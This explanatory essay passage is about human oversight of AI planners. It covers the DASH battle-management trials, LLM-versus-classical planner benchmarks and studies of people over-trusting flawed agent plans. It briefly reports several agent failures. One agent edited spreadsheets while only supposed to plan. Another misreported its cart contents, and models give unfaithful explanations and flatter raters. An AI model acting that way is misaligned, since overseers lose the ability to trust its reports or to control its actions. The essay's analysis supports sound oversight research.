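| Software | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Under a minute |
| Reported quality | Software "on par" with people | Best tool 97% viable; people 48% |

The official account of DASH-2 is Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. Six companies and one Air Force team had two weeks to develop their software. Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Henley doesn't say how many of the 300 were meaningfully different from one another, a property FOX-GA's designers had worked hard to achieve.

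Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, was more cautious than the official account. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he said the computer's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle, such as not choosing the right sensor for the weather. He expected people would have to keep checking the plans for the foreseeable future, but thought developers could reduce the errors if they had more than two weeks.

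His remarks don't necessarily contradict the claim that accuracy was on par with people's, since people also make plans that won't work. But software with the same error rate as people can require more checking, because it produces many more plans. Henley reports that in one case a single change to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90. At 70 percent, 1,800 of 6,000 solutions would be invalid.

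Suppose an officer needs two minutes to check an option. Checking ten would take her 20 minutes, longer than the 16 minutes in which the people working by hand wrote three. If she stopped at the first sound option, 70 percent were sound, and she always recognised them, she would check fewer than one and a half on average and finish in about three minutes. This would save time but give up most of the choice that the extra options were meant to provide. It also depends on her spotting subtle errors in plans she didn't write.

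### What 97 percent against 48 percent compares

DASH-3 took place in Las Vegas in September 2025, with personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain. The problems included rerouting aircraft after their base was damaged and protecting a disabled ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who led the programme, as saying that the "best in machine-class" solutions were 97 percent viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent for the solutions people produced.

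The 97 percent is therefore the best tool's score, and the 48 percent is the overall score for people. Reporting only the highest score raises the figure even when the tools are equally good. If seven tools each had a true success rate of 85 percent and each produced 30 plans, chance alone would raise the highest score to about 93 percent on average. An increase of that size can't explain a gap of 49 points, so the best tool probably did beat these people on these problems. But we can't tell from the published figures whether the typical tool did, or how the best human team scored.

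They also leave out the number of plans behind each percentage. Henley doesn't say who decided whether a plan was viable, or whether the judges knew which plans came from software. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* says only that the Air Force evaluated the plans. The CADET study was small, but it described its judges, hid from them who had made each plan and reported how much the grades varied. Without such details, outsiders can't tell what "viable" meant or whether the judges applied the standard consistently.

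Ohlund gave Breaking Defense several reasons for caution. The Air Force had deliberately chosen problems outside the participants' usual training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Participants had about 20 pages of briefing documents to absorb and an hour to solve the problems, and the organisers kept them under stress on purpose. Unlike the computer, Ohlund said, many of them forgot or misremembered details.

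The comparison still has some value under these conditions, because staffs do face unfamiliar problems under pressure and a program that stores every figure in a briefing would help them. But the 48 percent doesn't measure how well experienced planners do their normal work.

The winning tool's developers had also adjusted the spreadsheets, put the data into a consistent form and translated the written guidance before the exercise. MYCIN's evaluation also used prepared case summaries, and the time reported for CADET left out entering the outline. In an operation, someone would have to prepare new data as it arrived, and if that took an hour, producing a plan in under a minute would save much less time than it seems.

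The simulation also couldn't fully include weather, so people announced effects such as a closed airfield. The error that Claude had described after DASH-2 involved choosing a sensor to suit the weather, so DASH-3 may have given the tools fewer chances to make that kind of mistake. Ohlund also said his team had observed no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output from the AI. The organisers monitored for them, but Henley doesn't say how thoroughly.

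None of the tools was ready for operational use, and producing courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for developing an executable plan. Henley's article describes the results as a foundation for further DASH experiments in 2026.

### Whether people caught the bad plans

The Air Force says that people will make the final decisions, so the most useful measure would be the quality of the plans they approve after seeing the software's proposals. DASH-2 ended with demonstrations that compared people working alone with people working with machines, and an Air Force research unit collected data on performance, workload and teamwork. But Henley's articles mostly report the software's speed and the quality of its output. They don't give the number of faulty plans people caught or sound ones they rejected.

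First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH-3, said she began as a sceptic. Her trust grew as she came to see some of the AI's output as "about 80% solutions", imperfect but a good foundation. Her account is encouraging evidence that people could work with the tools, but it doesn't show that their trust matched the tools' reliability, because automation bias would also make trust grow.

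If people under stress forget the briefing and write plans that fail half the time, they may also forget the detail that would expose a flaw in the computer's plan. Checking can be easier than planning, because a reviewer can look up one missile's range without planning a whole operation. But only about three in every 100 of the best tool's plans would be faulty, and a tired officer who had already approved 30 good plans could easily miss a subtle fault.

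The Air Force could measure this with the same kinds of problem. It could have one group of officers review the software's plans and a second group plan alone. Judges who didn't know where each plan came from could then score the plans each group approved, along with the software's unreviewed plans. Some of the software's plans would need deliberate faults, including the kind Claude described, so that there were enough to count. If the reviewed plans scored no better than the unreviewed ones, the officers' review would not be making the decision safer, even though they would be taking responsibility for it.

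## How learned AI planners differ from the earlier tools

Most of the planners described so far, from STRIPS to CADET, worked from hand-written descriptions of actions. A learned planner, such as the language model that drafted most of two Perseverance drives, gets its ability from training instead. It can plan for situations that nobody has described formally, and the best recent models also rival classical planners on formally described problems. But the person who approves a learned planner's plan may have less to check it against.

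### Checking a plan against a model

Anyone with the STRIPS description of the truck problem can check a plan for it by testing the first action's preconditions, updating the facts, and doing the same for each later action. Suppose a language model's plan is to load the flour, load the timber, drive from the depot to the workshop, and unload the timber there. The plan fails at the third step because no road in the description joins the depot to the workshop. A program can check very long plans this way, whether a classical planner, a language model or a person wrote them.

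If the driver types her problem into a chat window, she may get the same plan in ordinary sentences. But nobody has written the list of roads and preconditions that a program would need to check the plan, so she has to find the mistake herself. Avoiding the work of writing that list is one of the main reasons to use a language model.

### Language models on the planners' own problems

Early language models planned badly even when given a complete formal description of the task. As Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) recount in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, influential studies from 2023 and 2024 concluded that the models could not reliably solve even simple planning tasks. One common benchmark involved restacking at most five blocks. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (July 2025) still found that none of nine models planned robustly across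 five kinds of problem. They did well on simpler tasks but struggled when they had to coordinate resources.

Corrêa and colleagues tested newer models, and a later revision of their paper includes some from 2026. They generated 45 new tasks for each of eight kinds of problem from an international planning competition, including restacking as many as 477 blocks. Each model received a formal description of each task and had one attempt to solve it, without outside tools. VAL, a standard plan checker, rejected invalid plans. Three classical planners had up to 30 minutes for each task.

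The researchers also disguised the tasks by replacing every meaningful name, such as "truck" or "drive", with a random string. A classical planner does not use the names' meanings, so renaming does not change its results.

| Planner | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with disguised names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |
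| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

These results overturn the earlier conclusion that language models can't plan. It is less clear that the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, has passed the best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu. Gemini's lead depends heavily on one kind of task, making sandwiches for children with allergies, where it solved 44 and Scorpion Maidu solved 23. Without those tasks, Scorpion Maidu would lead 211 to 201.

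Disguising the names lowered the score of every language model that had solved any tasks, so those models all made some use of what the names meant. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning text shows that it still often recognised four of the eight kinds of problem, and it may have seen similar tasks in training. But with the names disguised, it solved seven fewer tasks across those four kinds and seven fewer across the other four, so recognition doesn't seem to explain its strong results.

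The language models also need far more computing power. The classical planners typically solved tasks within seconds on a single processor core, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory.

Every task in this experiment came with a complete model, which is the most important feature for a human reviewer. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to produce a valid plan for 115 of the 360 tasks, and VAL identified every failure. A driver with only a chat window would have to notice such failures herself in plans that can run to hundreds of steps.

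### Adding a checker from outside

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) proposed using language models to generate candidate plans and supply approximate knowledge, while separate programs check each candidate against an explicit model. If a plan fails, the checking programs send the errors they found back to the language model, which generates another candidate.

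Suppose a language model produces a valid plan 60 percent of the time, and its attempts succeed or fail independently. Three attempts would all fail 6.4 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), so a system with a checker would find a valid plan 93.6 percent of the time. Without a checker, the user would have three plans and no reliable way to choose between them. The real gain is probably smaller, because a model that fails a hard task once is more likely to fail it again.

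The claim in the paper's title that language models can't plan is now out of date, but there is still good reason to check their plans. A sound checker can test every precondition, so the driver can concentrate on what the model might have left out, such as the flood.

The checker is only as good as that model, however, and somebody has to write it. A language model can draft it, but the driver would have to check the draft, as with the dispatcher's rule about the clinic. A mistake in the draft could affect every plan the checker approves.

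### Errors that read well

A STRIPS plan is a bare list of actions, while a language model can present a bad plan in clear, well-organised prose. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how people respond to such plans. Its results cover 248 people who worked on six simulated everyday tasks with an agent, a program that takes actions as well as answering questions. The agent, which used GPT-3.5, wrote a plan for each task and then carried it out.

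The researchers randomly divided people into four groups. One group could edit the plan, one could correct the agent's actions, one could do both, and one could do neither. Three of the initial plans were flawed and three were sound. Everyone said whether they trusted the plan to lead to a correct outcome.

The trust figures below are calculated from the study's calibration scores and cover the 127 people who couldn't edit the plans. The last column gives the results when nobody could edit or correct anything.

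| Task | Plan quality (out of 5) | People who trusted the plan | Correct results without human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 84% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3 | 84% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | 3 | 94% | 44% |
| Set alarms | 5 | 95% | 95% |
| Book flights | 5 | 86% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

On average, 87 percent of people trusted the flawed plans, the same share as trusted the sound ones.

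The study counted trust in any flawed plan as a mistake. This is a little harsh for the credit card plan, because the agent usually got that task right. But people also did poorly when judged by results, since more than 80 percent trusted the plans for the two tasks that almost always failed.

The fault in the currency plan was easy to miss. The plan put two exchanges into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it left out the second exchange. Participants had learned this rule in a tutorial, but the combined step read naturally. The Japan plan had no fault, and the agent usually failed later, by choosing an itinerary that didn't match the request.

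Letting people edit the plans didn't help them judge which to trust. Of the 121 who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. They improved the currency plan slightly, from a score of 2 to between 2.3 and 2.4. The sound plans already had the highest possible score, 5, so edits could not improve them, but some people made them worse, which lowered their scores to between 4.3 and 4.8. Editing also took more mental effort and left people less confident in the plan.

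A current model would presumably write fewer flawed plans than GPT-3.5, which solved none of Corrêa and colleagues' tasks. But people would not necessarily catch a larger share of the flaws, because they would see fewer errors to learn from, as with the repair technician and the more accurate program.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried to make people examine plans more carefully. The 214 participants reviewed AI-generated plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans had a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving their final judgment, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step, and another had to consider what would happen if an important step failed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

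The group that looked for assumptions accepted significantly fewer flawed plans than the group that imagined a failure, but neither group differed significantly from the people who just clicked. In a second analysis, which adjusted for individual differences, people who looked for assumptions were less accurate than those who just clicked. That analysis reverses both the order of all four groups and which tasks people judged more accurately, so the researchers may have coded its outcome backwards. For now, the study is weak evidence that either question helps.

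Attention can also fade within a single session. For *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, He, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 13 people at an industry research lab to repair faulty plans displayed as linked boxes. Ten preferred to inspect and clean up a plan before running it. But as the session went on, people trusted the program's editing help more and checked its work less, and tired participants accepted plausible results that they would have verified earlier. The sample was small and came from one lab, but the sessions lasted less than three hours, so attention may fade further over a dispatcher's full workday.

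Confidence is a poor guide to whether someone has checked properly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced code with hidden defects. They often missed the defects but were still highly confident, because they ran only general checks or misread evidence of a fault. Someone reading a plan has even less to test than these participants, who were reviewing finished code.

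### Reasons that may not be the real ones

When a physician asked MYCIN why it needed a fact, the program displayed the rule it was applying. The rule might be wrong, but it was why the program asked. A language model asked to explain its output generates more text, and *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) notes that this explanation may not match the process that produced the output.

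Suppose the driver asks a language model why its plan delivers the flour first, and it replies that flour spoils in damp air. The real cause may be that she mentioned the flour first in her request. If she points out that the flour is in sealed tins, the model may offer a new reason and keep the same order. The first reason might still be useful as a reminder to consider damp. But checking that a reason is true doesn't tell her whether it influenced the plan.

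An agent's account of its own actions can also be wrong. In one study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a participant asked an agent to put a pizza in an online shopping cart and then added two side dishes. The agent reported in its log that the cart contained three items, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two.

In a second study, the researchers gave people an agent's finished work and asked whether its answer was correct. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. Participants found the fewest errors when they saw a flowchart of that process, and the most when they saw a summary that set out the task's requirements. A third study tested an improved display, which helped people find errors faster but didn't make them meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the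 agent was right. Each study had only 12 participants, so these results are tentative.

Some reviewers also assume that an agent will do what its plan describes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, the agent produced the wrong result in 235 of the 717 cases where its plan had the highest quality score. Nearly all of these failures came from a wrong detail or an action the agent couldn't carry out, and nobody could have found them by reading the plan.

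### No fixed set of blind spots

A driver who uses the same classical planner every morning can learn that it has no information about floods or a particular farm lane. Those gaps stay the same until somebody changes the planner's model. A language model will accept requests to plan a delivery route, a wedding or an evacuation, usually without indicating which of them it handles badly.

A language model's weaknesses in planning can be hard to predict. In Corrêa and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks that involved collecting spanners and tightening nuts, but only 16 of the 45 that involved coordinating planetary rovers. Classical planners were uneven too. LAMA solved every elevator task but only 10 of the 45 about painting floor tiles. However, a classical planner that can't solve a problem normally returns no plan, while a language model may return a faulty one. A reviewer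 therefore needs to know a language model's weaknesses much more than a classical planner's.

What a user learns about one version of a model may not apply to the next. GPT-4.1 solved 20 tasks and GPT-5 solved 205, so someone who had learned to distrust GPT-4.1 would reject too many of GPT-5's plans. Newer versions can also do worse. Gemini 3 Pro solved 39 of the disguised block-stacking tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 31, although some of that drop may be chance because each model had only one attempt per task.

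An organisation can reduce this problem by using a language model for one job and tracking its mistakes. Penda Health used its model only to review clinic visits, which let researchers measure how often its red warnings were right. This approach gives up some of the model's flexibility, but reviewers can learn what to look for.

### Training that rewards approval

People's opinions of a plan had no effect on how STRIPS searched for it. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings, to make the kinds of answer people prefer more common. If people rate a plan before anyone has carried it out, this training rewards plans that look right to the raters.

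The trust figures from *Plan-Then-Execute* suggest how training a planner on reviewers' ratings could go wrong. If reviewers approved 87 percent of both flawed and sound plans, training on their ratings would not favour sound plans. If smoother writing then raised approval of flawed plans to 92 percent, training would favour smoothly written flawed plans over plainer sound ones. Developers can avoid this by rewarding plans that pass a checker or work in practice, but then each task needs either a model to check the plan against or a trial.

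*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites evidence that people reward agreement. Models prone to flattery validated users more often than human judges did in the same situations, and users preferred and trusted these models more than less flattering ones. In some real conversations with Claude, users' beliefs, values or actions became less aligned with reality, yet the users rated those conversations favourably.

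These findings don't come from planning tasks, so they don't show how often a model approves a bad plan because its user favors it. The danger would be greatest in a critiquing system, whose purpose is to find fault. It isn't inevitable, though, since early versions of Penda's tool erred the other way and gave clinicians too many warnings.

A language model can also generate arguments for its plan. *Plan-Then-Execute* cites fact-checking research in which convincing explanations led people to rely on language models when the models were wrong. The pilots on the San Antonio flight saw only a map and some figures. A language model could have added a paragraph on why the gap between the storms was likely to stay open, and a pilot who already preferred the eastern route might have found it persuasive.

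### Planners that also act

The DASH tools proposed options for people to choose from, and Claude's Mars routes were checked in a simulation and by the rover's drivers before the rover moved. Many agents carry out their own plans, for example by booking flights or changing files. A person reviewing such a plan also needs to know that the agent will wait for her approval and do only what she approves.

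Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem while adding a planning mode to an agent for Excel spreadsheets. They report in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* that, in early tests, a single agent with instructions for both planning and acting sometimes tried to edit the spreadsheet when it was only supposed to plan, and sometimes tried to change the plan while carrying it out. They solved this by building two agents and giving the planning agent no tools for editing spreadsheets.

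An unwanted spreadsheet edit is usually easy to undo, but the same behaviour could be costly in an agent that can transfer money. Withholding the tool, as the researchers did, is also more dependable than a stricter instruction, which the agent may fail to follow.

Another safeguard is to require approval for individual actions. Magentic-UI, the system that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied, asks the user before it does anything irreversible. This works only if people read the requests, and physicians' responses to drug alerts suggest that people may stop reading them if there are too many. Participants in the Magentic-UI study also wanted to leave the agent running while they did other work. One found it hard to understand what had happened if he didn't check immediately.

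Step-by-step control helped with the Japan trip in *Plan-Then-Execute*, but most results were still wrong. When people could correct the agent's actions but not its plan, the share of correct results rose from 6 to 23 percent.

### What the older tools could not do

The driver who had no way to tell STRIPS about the farm lane can describe it to a language model in one sentence and ask for a new plan. MAPGEN's operators wanted to ask what they would have to give up to let the rover drive farther, and a language model will at least attempt an answer. For many everyday problems, the choice is between a language model and no planning software, because nobody will write a formal model of a household budget.

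A language model can also ask questions before it plans. Kumar and colleagues had 24 people use their Excel agent with and without its planning mode. In planning mode, the agent asked 99 clarifying questions, and people answered 88 of them. They gave 44 percent of their requirements in those answers. They gave only 14 percent after the agent had started editing, compared with 41 percent without the planning mode. These results partly answer the objection that planners need a complete goal before users know what they want.

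Most people preferred the planning mode, but the finished spreadsheets were similar with or without it. Only ten of the 24 asked for changes to the first plan, and two edited it directly, although 14 praised the ability to do so. The questions may have settled most of the issues before the plan appeared, or people may not have read it closely. We can't tell which from the number of changes, a limitation that also applies to override rates.

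Language models are fairly good at revising plans when someone tells them exactly what to change. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* tested this by breaking sound plans in known ways and giving a language model instructions for repairing them. When the model rewrote the whole plan, it left at least 97 percent of the other steps unchanged on average for each type of repair. On a set of arithmetic problems, the repaired plans gave the right answer 84 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent when the model saw and rewrote only the selected part. A user with a vague complaint would probably get worse results, and unlike MAPGEN's operators, she would have no rule to keep the new plan close to the old one.

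GPT-5 solved 53 more tasks with ordinary names than with random strings, so it was using knowledge that the formal description didn't contain. That knowledge can be useful. A classical planner can't use the meaning of the word "truck", but a language model might warn that flour needs to stay dry, or that a road beside a river could flood, without anyone having written a rule about either.

Corrêa and colleagues suggest combining this flexibility with the guarantees of classical planning. The driver could describe the farm lane in her own words, and a language model could translate this into a new fact for the formal model. A classical planner would then find the route. The driver would have one new line to check, stating that a lane joins the depot to the workshop, and she already knows whether that is true.
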